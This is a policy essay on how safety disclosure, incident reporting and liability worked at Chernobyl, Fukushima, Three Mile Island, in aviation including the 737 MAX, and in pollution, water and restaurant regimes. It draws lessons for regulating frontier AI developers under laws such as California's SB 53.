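After the accident, the NRC proposed to fine Metropolitan Edison only $155,000, the legal maximum, according to Time's *Scathing Look at Nuclear Safety*. The utility tried to recover $4 billion from the NRC for failing to tell it about Davis-Besse, but the agency rejected the complaint, according to Devanney's *TMI Lessons*.

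### The control rods at Chernobyl

The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, in April 1986 had a fault in its emergency shutdown system. Operators stop a reactor by inserting control rods, which absorb the neutrons that keep the reaction going. In Chernobyl's RBMK design, inserting rods from their fully withdrawn position could briefly speed up the reaction in the lower part of the core. The operators had withdrawn nearly all the rods during a test. Inserting them was probably a decisive step in the explosion, though nobody may ever know for certain.

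The International Atomic Energy Agency's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1993), in which the agency's advisers revised their original findings, reports that engineers discovered this fault in 1983 at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania. The chief designer told the other RBMK plants about it and promised to change the design, but did not. The plants also did not adopt the operating restrictions he recommended. Many people apparently thought the dangerous conditions would never arise.

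According to the IAEA, the staff at Chernobyl did not know what had happened in a 1975 accident at the Leningrad plant, or why. Some experts regard that accident as a precursor to Chernobyl. The staff also did not realise that keeping enough control rods in the core was essential for a safe shutdown, and thought of it mainly as a way to balance the reactor's power.

A duty to tell other plants about the rods would have added little, because the designer had already told them. Publication might have done more, since outsiders could evidently find the fault once they had some data. Soviet experts left the fault out when they presented data on the accident to foreign scientists in August 1986. Western analysts had trouble reproducing the explosion from that data and seem to have been the first to suggest the fault publicly. Soviet experts acknowledged it in 1987. But in 1983 the Soviet Union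 had no independent regulator to act on such a discovery, and critics had little means of forcing a regulator to act.

Anatoly Dyatlov, the senior engineer on duty at Chernobyl, was punished before the facts were clear and spent four years in prison. In *How it was* (Dyatlov, 1991), he blamed the accident entirely on the design. The IAEA's advisers withdrew several of their accusations against the operators but still considered some of the operators' decisions very poor.

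### The tsunami estimate at Fukushima

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) obtained its licences for Fukushima Daiichi between 1966 and 1972 on the assumption that no tsunami there would exceed 3.1 metres. It raised the figure to 5.7 metres in 2002 and later to 6.1. In 2008 a new calculation gave wave heights of more than 15 metres, according to the Investigation Committee on the Accident at the Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations' *Executive Summary of the Interim Report* (2011). The main reactor buildings stood about 10 metres above sea level. On March 11, 2011, a tsunami of more than 15 metres struck the plant and knocked out almost all its power, and three reactors melted down.

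TEPCO's managers disregarded the calculation because they considered it hypothetical. It moved the source of an earlier tsunami from further north to the Fukushima coast. A spokesman defended this view in Nuclear Engineering International's *TEPCO rebuts media reports about 2008 tsunami predictions*. The objection was not scientifically absurd, but another estimate, based on a tsunami in the year 869, came out above 9 metres, and the government's investigators thought that the short historical record was itself a reason to take precautions.

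The regulator also knew, because TEPCO gave it results in 2009 and again in March 2011, but the regulator did not ask for any specific protection. *Japan planned review of tsunami risk, but too late* (Kageyama, 2012) reported that the last meeting took place four days before the disaster. A separate parliamentary inquiry, the Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission, found that the regulator had published nothing about its evaluations of the tsunami defences and had kept no records. It also found that TEPCO resisted new safety rules partly because they might weaken its position in lawsuits. The threat of liability therefore gave the company a reason not to admit that the plant needed work.

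A public disclosure rule would probably have helped more at Fukushima than at Three Mile Island or Chernobyl. Seismologists, local politicians and shareholders would have had nearly three years to ask how a plant with defences designed for a 6-metre tsunami could be safe from a possible 15-metre one. Installing watertight doors and putting generators on higher ground would have taken less time than building a new sea wall. However, TEPCO would no doubt have heavily qualified the published estimate, and a rule that covered preliminary calculations might have discouraged it from making them.

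### Peer review behind closed doors

In 1979, after Three Mile Island, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to evaluate one another's plants and share lessons from incidents. Such sharing had been missing after the incident at Davis-Besse. INPO's reviewers are highly critical, but they report in private. According to Claims Journal (2010), chief executives must attend meetings where those with poorly performing plants answer for them in front of the others.

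INPO can do more than embarrass people. In its first 15 years it persuaded some companies to shut plants or delay opening them until they had fixed particular problems, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. Its ratings also affect what a plant pays the industry's own insurance company. Members had good reasons to cooperate, since each would owe retrospective premiums for another's accident and a second meltdown might have turned the public against all of them. Most utilities also served separate territories in INPO's early years, so they could help a neighbour without losing customers, whereas frontier AI developers compete for the same customers.

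INPO has shared its reports with the NRC since 1982, as Judge Edwards recorded in an early ruling on public access to them. The Critical Mass Energy Project, a campaign group, had requested the reports under the Freedom of Information Act, and the NRC had refused. The reports drew on candid comments from plant employees, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992). In 1992 a federal appeals court sided with the NRC, holding that the government may withhold commercial information that a company provides voluntarily and would not normally publish.

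Information that a company must give the government gets less protection from disclosure than information it volunteers. In *Exemption 4 Under Critical Mass* (1993), the Department of Justice told officials to keep applying the older test to required information. To withhold it, they had to show that disclosure would cause some harm, such as to the company's competitive position. An agency that made INPO's reports compulsory would therefore risk making them public, and employees who expected that might say less.

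It is hard to say how much safer INPO has made American reactors, because the NRC tightened its own rules over the same period. Neither INPO nor the tighter rules prevented extensive corrosion on the lid of the reactor vessel at Davis-Besse, which workers found in March 2002 after the NRC had let the plant postpone a shutdown for inspection. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), from Congress's auditors, called it the most serious safety issue at a commercial plant since Three Mile Island.

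Private disclosure works best when the people who receive the information want to use it. The utilities that never heard about the first Davis-Besse incident would have had good reason to retrain their operators if they had known about it. At Fukushima, the company and its regulator both had the tsunami estimate and found it convenient not to act on it, so telling another insider would probably have achieved little.

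### Who paid for Fukushima?

On paper, Japan's liability law is much tougher than the Price-Anderson Act. A 1961 statute makes nuclear plant operators strictly liable, without limit, for the damage they cause. But TEPCO only had to hold ¥120 billion of cover for Fukushima Daiichi, less than 1% of the losses a court later attributed to the accident.

TEPCO could not pay the rest. In 2011 the government set up a fund, with contributions from other nuclear operators, to advance the company money for compensation. In 2012 it put ¥1 trillion into TEPCO and took control. Unlimited liability had become something like the American system, with a small layer of insurance, contributions from the rest of the industry, and government backing for both. Victims received far more than they would have from a bankrupt company. TEPCO's managers may have expected this support, since the parliamentary inquiry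 found that they ran the company on the understanding that the government would take final responsibility.

A group of 48 shareholders sued TEPCO's managers on the company's behalf, and in July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four former executives to pay the company ¥13.32 trillion, or $97 billion (Fortune, 2022). Divided equally, that would have been about $24 billion each. The prospect of losing everything might well frighten an executive, but the four could pay only a small fraction of the award, and the rest added nothing to the threat.

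On June 6, 2025, the Tokyo High Court overturned the award. It found that a tsunami of that size had not been foreseeable (JURIST, *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling*, 2025) and that experts' long-term predictions were not "pressing data" that required immediate action (MarketBeat, *Japanese court rejects damage claims against utility executives over Fukushima disaster*, 2025). The shareholders said they would appeal. Three months earlier, the Supreme Court had ended the criminal case by clearing two of the executives (CNIC, *Former TEPCO Management Not Responsible for Fukushima Nuclear Disaster?*); a third had died.

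The parliamentary inquiry had concluded that the direct causes of the accident were all foreseeable. Investigators could ask whether a prudent company would have prepared for an unlikely disaster, while the High Court judges had to decide whether these particular managers had evidence strong enough to oblige them to act. Before a first catastrophe, the evidence will often be a disputed calculation like TEPCO's. Under the High Court's reasoning, managers who leave such a calculation unconfirmed may face less legal risk than managers who confirm it.

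## What does aviation show about reporting failures before they kill?

Fear of lawsuits gave TEPCO a reason not to admit that Fukushima needed work. Pilots have a similar reason to hide their mistakes, because they could lose their licences. Aviation regulators therefore promise not to punish most people who report their own errors, and they combine this promise with licensing and compulsory reports. Flying has become very safe under this system, but the system did not prevent two new Boeing airliners from crashing in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

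### Who has to tell whom

American aviation law collects safety information in four ways.

| Part | Who discloses | Who sees the information | Limits on punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design certification | The manufacturer | Mostly the regulator | None for deceiving the regulator |
| Mandatory defect reports | Manufacturers and airlines | The regulator, and the public in part | Leniency for companies that disclose and fix their own violations |
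| Voluntary error reports | Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others | NASA, then the public without names | The regulator waives most penalties |
| Accident investigation | Anyone with evidence | Investigators, then the public | Victims cannot use the investigators' conclusions in a damages suit |

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new airliner design before airlines can carry passengers in it. The manufacturer must show that any failure that would destroy the aircraft is extremely improbable, which regulators usually take to mean less than one in a billion flight hours. Test flights can't establish this, because by the rule of three they would have to total three billion hours without a failure. Engineers instead estimate the probability by combining the failure rates of individual parts with assumptions about how pilots will react.

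Once the aircraft is in service, its manufacturer and the airlines must report specified defects, such as fires and engine failures. The FAA can then order every owner of that type of aircraft to inspect or repair it. The agency often forgoes a fine when a company promptly reports and corrects its own violation, because it regards fines only as a means of getting companies to comply (FAA, 2006).

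After an accident, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates to establish the facts and the probable cause, as its chair explains in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026). The board is independent of the FAA, so it can find fault with the agency. Under the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on international aviation, investigators aim to prevent further accidents rather than assign blame. Prosecutors and victims can still bring cases, but they must build them without the board's conclusions.

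### TWA Flight 514

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, in cloud. A controller cleared it for the approach while it was still at 7,000 feet, and the captain took this as permission to descend at once to 1,800 feet. He noticed that his chart gave a minimum of 3,400 feet for part of the route, but kept to his decision. The aircraft hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board, according to US Deadly Events' *1974 — Dec 1, TWA Flight 514 Flies into Mt. Weather, VA*.

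Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. The pilots reported it because United had recently promised not to punish crews for what they reported. United discussed the incident with the FAA's staff at Dulles and reminded its pilots to check the minimum altitudes. But there was no established way to warn other airlines' pilots, as NASA's *From There to Here, With Your Support* (1996) explains.

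A reporting system might have warned the TWA crew, but the FAA already knew about the danger. The accident report, NTSB (1974), describes a July 1970 letter in which TWA told the FAA that confusion over such clearances could be disastrous. The US Air Force had raised a similar concern in 1967. The FAA issued a notice cautioning its controllers in December 1970, then cancelled it six months later.

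Witnesses told the investigators that people kept quiet about hazards because they feared punishment. In 1975 the FAA launched a voluntary reporting programme and soon asked NASA to run it, because NASA cannot discipline pilots. The resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System opened on April 15, 1976.

FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes the protection for a pilot who, for example, accidentally descends below an assigned altitude and sends NASA a report within 10 days. NASA removes the identifying details from the report and returns the time-stamped slip with the pilot's name. The FAA will not ask for the report or use it against the pilot. If the FAA learns of the mistake from someone else, it may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but the pilot can avoid a fine or suspension by producing the slip.

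The waiver does not cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents or pilots who prove unfit to fly. It also excludes anyone the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years. With these limits, the waiver does little to weaken enforcement. A pilot can't plan to break a rule and then escape the penalty by filing a report, and the FAA would never have heard of many honest mistakes without the reports.

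### How much safer has reporting made flying?

NASA receives more than 10,000 aviation safety reports a month, about four times as many as in early 1996. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), the total has passed 2.3 million, and analysts have sent more than 8,150 alerts to organisations that could fix a hazard, or about one for every 280 reports. Anyone can search a public database of the reports, although NASA does not verify them.

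Flying has become safer even in the past decade. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counts one fatal accident for every 3.5 million flights between 2012 and 2016 and one for every 5.6 million between 2021 and 2025, a fall of about 38% in the rate. However, 2025 was worse than the recent average, with eight fatal accidents and 394 deaths on board. That year had 51 accidents of all kinds in 38.7 million flights, or 1.32 per million.

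Nobody knows how much of the improvement came from reporting. NASA itself calls the number of accidents prevented "unknowable", though it can point to changes that drew on its reports, including a 1981 rule against unnecessary conversation in the cockpit at critical moments. Other things also improved. The Flight Safety Foundation considers equipment that warns pilots of nearby terrain one of the main reasons for the fall in fatal accidents, and that equipment might have saved Flight 514 even if no pilot had filed a report.

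The number of reports is a poor measure of safety, because a fall could mean people made fewer mistakes or stopped reporting them. The Air Charter Safety Foundation, which runs a reporting programme for business aviation, was unsure which had caused a recent decline, according to AIN (2025). In a later review, ACSF (2026) concluded that its data could show where risk was concentrated but not how much it had changed.

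Comparing regions does not settle the question either, because aircraft age, airport quality and types of flight differ too much between them for the comparison to isolate the effect of reporting. IATA found that governments completed only 63% of accident reports from 2019 to 2023 in line with the Chicago Convention. Africa had the lowest completion rate, at 19%, and the highest accident rate in 2025, which fits the theory that published lessons prevent accidents. But the former Soviet states in the Commonwealth of Independent States had the highest completion rate, at 81%, and the second-highest accident rate.

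Airlines may also learn less from near misses than the volume of reports suggests. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) found that airlines improved after accidents, including those of other airlines, but changed their procedures after near misses only if the danger was obvious, as The Daily Universe (2016) reported.

A regulator can collect warnings without acting on them. On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter collided over Washington with an American Airlines jet that was about to land, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The FAA had reports of more than 80 serious close calls between helicopters and passenger aircraft, according to Michigan Public (2026). After one near miss, a working group asked the FAA to move or remove the helicopter route, but the FAA did neither, as the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils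 Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation* recounts.

FAA staff had mostly reviewed the close encounters one at a time to see whether anyone had broken a rule. NTSB investigators also found that employees feared retaliation and that managers discouraged reports that made their facility look bad, according to the Washington Examiner's *NTSB*. Promising pilots immunity does not protect air traffic staff who fear their own managers. The board listed the FAA's placement of the route and its failure to act on data and recommendations among the causes of the accident.

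### What Boeing withheld about the 737 MAX

The 737 MAX was a new version of an airliner from the 1960s. Its larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without the pilots' command. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. Boeing originally meant it to work only at high speed, but in 2016 engineers extended it to low speeds, like those just after take-off, and let it move the tail stabiliser about four times as far.

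Boeing wanted pilots of older 737s to need only a short computer course before flying the MAX. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. In the statement of facts it accepted in 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had misled FAA officials about the change to MCAS. Those officials, who were responsible for training requirements, removed MCAS from their report, so U.S. airlines' manuals and training materials did not explain it.

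Boeing also had evidence that pilots might react too slowly. Its safety assessment assumed that they would respond to a false activation within about four seconds. A congressional investigation found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and had considered the outcome catastrophic. It also found that Boeing had not told the FAA about this result.

The FAA had delegated much of the certification work, including the safety assessment that covered MCAS, to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf. Delegation makes some sense because the manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft better than officials do, but these employees were checking their own employer's work. The FAA could easily miss what Boeing chose not to mention, and different groups of FAA officials knew different parts of the design.

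The only clear precursor came too late, one day before the crash. On October 28, 2018, a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. The crew cut power to the motor that moves the stabiliser and landed safely, but they left important details out of their written report. Lion Air flew the aircraft again the next morning with a different crew, and it crashed into the sea, killing 189 people.

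The FAA then ordered airlines to tell pilots how to respond to the fault, in a directive that did not name MCAS. Some American pilots complained through NASA's system about what they had not been told, and one captain called the flight manual almost criminally insufficient. In December 2018 the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime of 30 to 45 years, or one every two or three years. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

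Less than five months later, on March 10, 2019, a second MAX, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed shortly after take-off, killing 157 people. Regulators around the world grounded the MAX within days.

The public first learned of the FAA's estimate at a congressional hearing that December. If the agency had published it a year earlier, foreign regulators, airlines and pilots' unions could have asked why the aircraft was still in service. This is a stronger case for public disclosure than the tsunami estimate at Fukushima, because a crash had already happened and a regulator could ground the fleet in a day.

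Promising leniency would probably not have persuaded Boeing to be open about MCAS. The FAA already let manufacturers report their own violations under a program described in *Aircraft Certification Service Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2016). A pilot who reports a mistake usually loses nothing, but Boeing might have had to pay for simulator training if it had been open, and no waiver of fines would have made up for that.

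### Seven years in the courts

In January 2021 the Department of Justice charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States by misleading the FAA. The same day, it filed an agreement to drop the charge later if Boeing kept certain promises, known as a deferred prosecution agreement. Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion, mostly as compensation to airlines and families. The fine was $243.6 million, equal to prosecutors' estimate of what the company had saved by avoiding simulator training.

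A fine equal to what a company saved by breaking the law is too small to deter, because even if prosecutors caught every offender, the company would be no worse off than if it had obeyed. But the grounding and its consequences cost Boeing much more than its fine, about $20 billion. Boeing was also not judgment-proof, since it could afford to compensate its victims. The crashes are therefore better evidence that people inside a company can misjudge or hide a danger than that Boeing's liability was too low.

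In May 2024 the department told the court that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to run an adequate fraud-prevention programme. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal that December, according to the Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*. In May 2025 the department signed a new agreement not to prosecute, under which Boeing would pay or invest about $1.1 billion, much of it in compensation for families and in Boeing's own safety and compliance work.

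Prosecutors argued that a jury might acquit Boeing at trial (McGraw Hill, *U.S. Appeals Court Refuses to Reopen Boeing 737 Max Criminal Case*, 2026). The risk was real, because a jury had already acquitted one of the two technical pilots in 2022. Judge O'Connor dismissed the charge on November 6, 2025. He said he had no power to refuse, although he thought the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability" (Insurance Journal, 2026).

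The victims' families appealed without success. On March 31, the Fifth Circuit ruled in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) that it could not review whether the dismissal served the public interest. It also held that the families could no longer challenge the 2021 agreement, because Boeing's breach had ended it. In 2023, the same court had called that challenge premature. The families' lawyer, writing on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), called this a cruel bait-and-switch. The court refused to rehear the case in May, according to *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* (Curley, 2026).

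Naoise Connolly Ryan, the widow for whom that case is named, did better in civil court. In August 2026 a Chicago jury awarded her family $29 million, according to *U.S. jury awards US$29M damages to Boeing 737 Max victim's family* (CP24, 2026). *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash* (Finn, 2026) reports that she also heard Boeing accept full responsibility for the Ethiopian crash in a public courtroom for the first time. If the families of all 346 victims received as much, the total would be about $10 billion.

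The criminal charge concerned deceit before either aircraft crashed. Prosecutors could in principle have brought it in 2017 as pre-harm enforcement, but nobody outside Boeing knew enough to suspect the deceit until people had died.

### The disclosure duties of 2020

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Manufacturers must now give the FAA the design details and possible failures of any system, such as MCAS, that can change an airliner's flight path without a command from the crew. They must update this information when the design changes or they discover something new, and the FAA can penalise a company that knowingly withholds it.

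The Act also requires the FAA to review a manufacturer's assumptions about pilots' reactions before the agency delegates decisions on critical new features. Manufacturers may not improperly pressure the employees who act for the FAA, and large manufacturers must run formal systems for finding and managing hazards.

These duties address what went wrong with MCAS fairly directly, but the information goes mostly to the regulator. They would not have required the FAA to publish its December 2018 estimate. They also did not prevent the collision over Washington, where the FAA had the data but did not analyse it properly.

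### Learning without a long record

Airlines operate about 106,000 flights a day. By the rule of three, they need about four weeks without a particular kind of accident to show that its risk is below one in a million per flight. A developer that releases ten AI models a year would need 300,000 years to show the same about its releases, even if every release were alike. Flight crews also have time to recover from many mistakes and report them, and a crash kills hundreds of people at most.

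The MAX was a harder case because the danger came from a new feature that few pilots knew existed. Decades of reports about older 737s could not have revealed it, and Lion Air had less than a day to act on the one clear precursor. The 2020 Act is a more useful precedent for new technology, since it requires a manufacturer to explain a hazardous feature before anyone flies with it.

Kierans and colleagues draw a similar lesson for AI from aviation's software standard, DO-178C, which requires developers to document their work so that outsiders can check it. They argue that such rules have helped innovation by reducing uncertainty about liability. But MCAS largely did what its designers had specified. Its main faults were the decision to rely on one sensor and the assumption about how quickly pilots would react, so checking the code against its specification would not have been enough.

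Aviation's incident-reporting rules are easiest to copy where a technology already produces small failures that people can recognise. Legislators have begun to require AI developers to report incidents, and protecting employees who admit mistakes could make those reports more candid. But if the first serious failure could be a catastrophe, regulators also need to see the developer's tests and assumptions before release.

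## How is disclosing safety practices meant to prevent harm, and does it?

A pre-harm transparency rule sets no safety standard, so publishing a company's safety tests prevents harm only if someone acts differently because of the information. That person might work for the company, an insurer, a regulator or a court, and each needs something different before they can act. Evidence from pollution, drinking water and restaurants suggests that disclosure can change how organisations behave, though some early results look weaker on closer inspection.

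### From a document to a safer product

Writing a plan can expose gaps before anyone outside the company reads it. Suppose a law made Calder Chemical describe how it tests its relief valves. The engineer drafting the description might discover that two departments each thought the other was testing the valve on the largest tank. Writing the description helps if the law requires specific answers and the engineer can get the problem fixed, but not if a consultant just fills in a template. Kierans and colleagues cite research by Juraku and Sugawara on Japanese nuclear regulation before Fukushima, which found that serious safety problems persisted despite formal compliance because the system encouraged people to overlook "uncomfortable knowledge".

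Outsiders can also find mistakes, as Western analysts seem to have done when they worked out the fault in Chernobyl's control rods from incomplete Soviet data. To do so, they need enough detail, early enough, to repeat the company's reasoning. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI developers, lets a company publish its risk assessment on the day it releases a model, according to a legislative analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53* (2025). A critic who finds a mistake in the assessment that day may improve the next model but is too late to stop the release.

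A published promise gives government lawyers something to enforce. They don't have to show that a company's practices were unsafe, only that it lied about them, which is roughly how the Department of Justice charged Boeing. SB 53 bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Enforcement also requires precise promises, someone willing to reveal a breach, and a penalty larger than what the company saves by the breach. Boeing's fine was not that large. Even when these conditions are met, a company can honestly disclose practices that are dangerous. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the law does not make developers reduce the risks they disclose.

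Customers, insurers and investors can respond to these disclosures by taking their money elsewhere. Customers care most about dangers to themselves, so someone choosing an AI model for office work has little reason to switch because another model is less likely to help a stranger build a weapon. Insurers and investors have more to lose, but they can lose only the value of the policy or the shares. Kierans and colleagues report research by Decker and Rauhut which found that insurers, credit rating agencies and courts increasingly judge nuclear operators by how well they manage risk overall, not just by whether they meet the legal minimum.

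Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, welcomed a draft of California's policy report, arguing that transparency could push companies into "positive-sum competitions with one another". Anthropic also has a self-interested reason to support such a rule. It said it already followed many of the draft's recommendations, so a rule would require few changes from it and would bind rivals that published less.

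Finally, disclosure gives courts a record of what a company knew and what its competitors were doing. Kierans and colleagues describe a 1932 case in which an American court found a tugboat owner at fault for lost cargo because the tug had no working radio receiver. Tugs commonly went without one, but a radio was cheap compared with the cargo. If several developers publish an inexpensive test that catches a serious danger, victims of a developer that skipped it can make the same argument. But if a developer could never pay for a catastrophe, a better record doesn't increase what it stands to lose.

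### The evidence dilemma

Regulators can use what companies disclose to write better rules later, and recent AI policy relies heavily on this argument. The International AI Safety Report, which nearly 100 experts prepared under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early on limited evidence may adopt useless or unnecessary rules, but waiting for strong evidence may leave society unprepared or make it too late to prevent the harm.

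*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned, recommended an approach it called "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains how SB 53 applies it. Developers have much of the technical expertise, so the law relies on them to choose their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them. Government bodies check these disclosures, and legislators can write stronger rules if the evidence calls for them. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a member of the Carnegie report's writing group, had co-led the California report, so one of the approach's designers helped write this account of it.

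An invented example shows when it makes sense to start with disclosure. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new technology will cause a $200 billion disaster. A strict rule would prevent the disaster but cost $15 billion in lost benefits, whether or not the technology is dangerous. Doing nothing has an expected cost of $20 billion, so the strict rule is the better of these two options.

The legislature could also start with a disclosure rule and adopt the strict rule only if the disclosures reveal a danger. If the disclosures have a 50% chance of revealing a real danger in time, the expected cost falls to $10.75 billion, and starting with disclosure is best. If the chance is only 20%, the expected cost is $16.3 billion, and the legislature should adopt the strict rule at once. The two approaches have the same expected cost when the chance is about 27%, and this threshold rises with the size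 of the possible disaster.

Reliable warning depends on regulators as well as documents. The FAA had data on close calls over Washington before the 2025 collision but did not analyse them properly. An AI regulator would need staff who understood developers' reports, results it could compare between companies, and time to act. Singer and colleagues think California must strengthen its capacity to evaluate models. They also point out that the subject moves fast, since several risks that had been hypothetical were documented in the year after SB 53 passed.

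### Toxic releases after Bhopal

In December 1984 a toxic gas leak from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Two years later Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory. Manufacturers that handle more than a set quantity of a listed chemical must report how much of it they release each year, but the law does not require them to release less. The Environmental Protection Agency publishes the reported figures for each plant.

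The economist James Hamilton found that companies in the inventory lost an average of about $4.1 million in stock market value on the day the first figures came out in June 1989. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen later found that the 40 companies whose share prices had fallen most went on to cut their emissions more than other companies in their industries. Reported releases fell by nearly half in roughly the first decade.

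It is hard to say how much of this fall the inventory caused. Every large manufacturer had to report, so there was no similar group of plants to compare them with, and Congress also tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990. The study by Konar and Cohen partly avoids this problem by comparing companies within the same industry, but companies that had polluted unusually heavily may also have had the cheapest opportunities to cut back.

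Some of the reductions also existed only in the reports. Companies mostly estimate their releases instead of measuring them, so a new estimation method can lower the reported figure without changing the amount released. In 2006, Scott de Marchi and Hamilton compared the reports with readings from government air monitors and found that large reported reductions did not always match the readings.

The reporting threshold also distorts the reported data. Suppose a plant uses 10,100 pounds of a solvent, just over the 10,000-pound threshold, and releases 2,000 pounds. The next year it uses 9,900 pounds and releases 1,960. It no longer has to report, so its releases appear to have fallen by 100% when they fell by 2%. Lori Bennear estimated in 2008 that thresholds could account for up to 40% of the decline reported in Massachusetts.

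The inventory is therefore decent evidence that publicity can affect share prices and influence some polluters, but weaker evidence of how much pollution publicity prevented. It provides little information about the risk of disasters like Bhopal, because it mainly records releases from ordinary operations, and a plant with very low annual emissions can still have a tank at risk of exploding.

### Drinking water

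Since the late 1990s, American water suppliers have had to give their customers an annual report on contaminants and any violations of drinking water standards. *The impacts of the "right to know"* (Bennear and Olmstead, 2008) examined 517 Massachusetts suppliers from 1990 to 2003 and found that larger suppliers, which had to mail the report to customers, reduced their total violations by 30% to 44%. According to the Transparency Policy Project, severe health violations fell by 40% to 57%.

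This is a better test than the Toxics Release Inventory because the suppliers had different duties. Bennear and Olmstead could compare large suppliers with small ones before and after the change. But large suppliers might have been improving faster for other reasons, such as better access to money for new treatment plants.

Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2023), in *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?*, extended the research to the whole country, using violations from 1990 to 2001. They matched similar water suppliers and compared how their records changed. Disclosure again reduced health violations significantly, so the earlier result was not limited to one state. The evidence was less robust for particular ways of delivering the report than for the basic duty to disclose.

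However, the record of violations may be incomplete. In a 2011 report cited by the Transparency Policy Project, Congress's auditors estimated that officials in the states they examined had failed to report or had misreported about a quarter of health violations to the federal government.

The water suppliers had few sales to lose, because most households cannot switch to another supplier. They may instead have feared angry customers and local politicians, or their managers may have started paying attention to figures that now carried their names. A transparency rule can therefore work without a competitive market. But the suppliers were disclosing breaches of limits that regulators had already set, so disclosure strengthened existing standards rather than replacing them.

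### Restaurant grades

For years, the best-known success story for disclosure was restaurant hygiene grading in Los Angeles, which began in 1998. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie compared Los Angeles with the rest of California from 1995 to 1999 and reported in 2003 that grading had cut hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 20%.

Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, reanalyzed the data and concluded that the finding did not hold up. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state in the years before grading began, so admissions would have fallen after the outbreak ended, with or without grading. When they ran the same analysis on other southern counties, which had not changed their grading, they found the same apparent benefit. They also noted that the original study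 had left out the most common foodborne pathogen after salmonella.

Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion in a reply, *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. They found that admissions in Los Angeles fell relative to the rest of California. The difference was large when compared with the central and northern counties, but not statistically significant when compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the policy might also have affected neighbouring counties.

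That is possible, but a regional outbreak explains the same pattern more simply. Ho and colleagues did not show that grading has no effect either, so the health effect of the Los Angeles grades is unknown. Because a few outbreaks account for most hospital admissions, chance strongly affects the totals, and the improved methods could have missed even a substantial benefit.

There is better evidence that diners respond to hygiene scores when they see them at the right moment. *Digitizing Disclosure* tested this in San Francisco by adding official scores to Yelp, the restaurant review site. Purchase intentions fell by 12% for low-scoring restaurants relative to higher-scoring ones. A prominent warning on the worst restaurants reduced purchase intentions by a further 9%, and restaurants that received it were less likely to get a second one.

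Grades can also become less informative over time. Ho's *Fudging the nudge* found that restaurant inspectors in San Diego inflated grades, while those in New York scored inconsistently. Inspectors have a reason to inflate grades, because a B may anger the restaurant's owner and nobody complains about an undeserved A.

### Disclosure that nobody uses

Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider made the broadest case against mandatory disclosure in their 2014 book *More Than You Wanted to Know*. Legislators require disclosures in many areas, such as mortgages, medical treatment and websites, because requiring disclosure is politically easier than regulating what companies do. But most people don't read the documents, cannot understand them if they do, and would struggle to use what they learned. Each new disclosure also competes with the others for the reader's attention. Ben-Shahar and Schneider think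 better formatting will not solve the problem, because the decisions that disclosures are meant to inform are complicated.

Their criticism is strongest where a rule relies on ordinary people to make an unfamiliar choice, such as picking a mortgage. A safety framework is a developer's published plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks from its models. It can be useful even if only a few hundred people read it, provided that some of them can find mistakes and cause trouble for the developer. Share prices fell in 1989 although very few investors can have read the whole Toxics Release Inventory; journalists and analysts read it for them.

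Ordinary people sometimes respond when a warning is quick and clear. In North Carolina, a researcher named Marcus studied what happened when water suppliers notified households of less serious violations. Bottled water sales rose by 40% on average if the notice came within a day, but later notices had no effect, according to Mountain Citizen's *When water safety violations arise, quick public notification can help prevent millions*.

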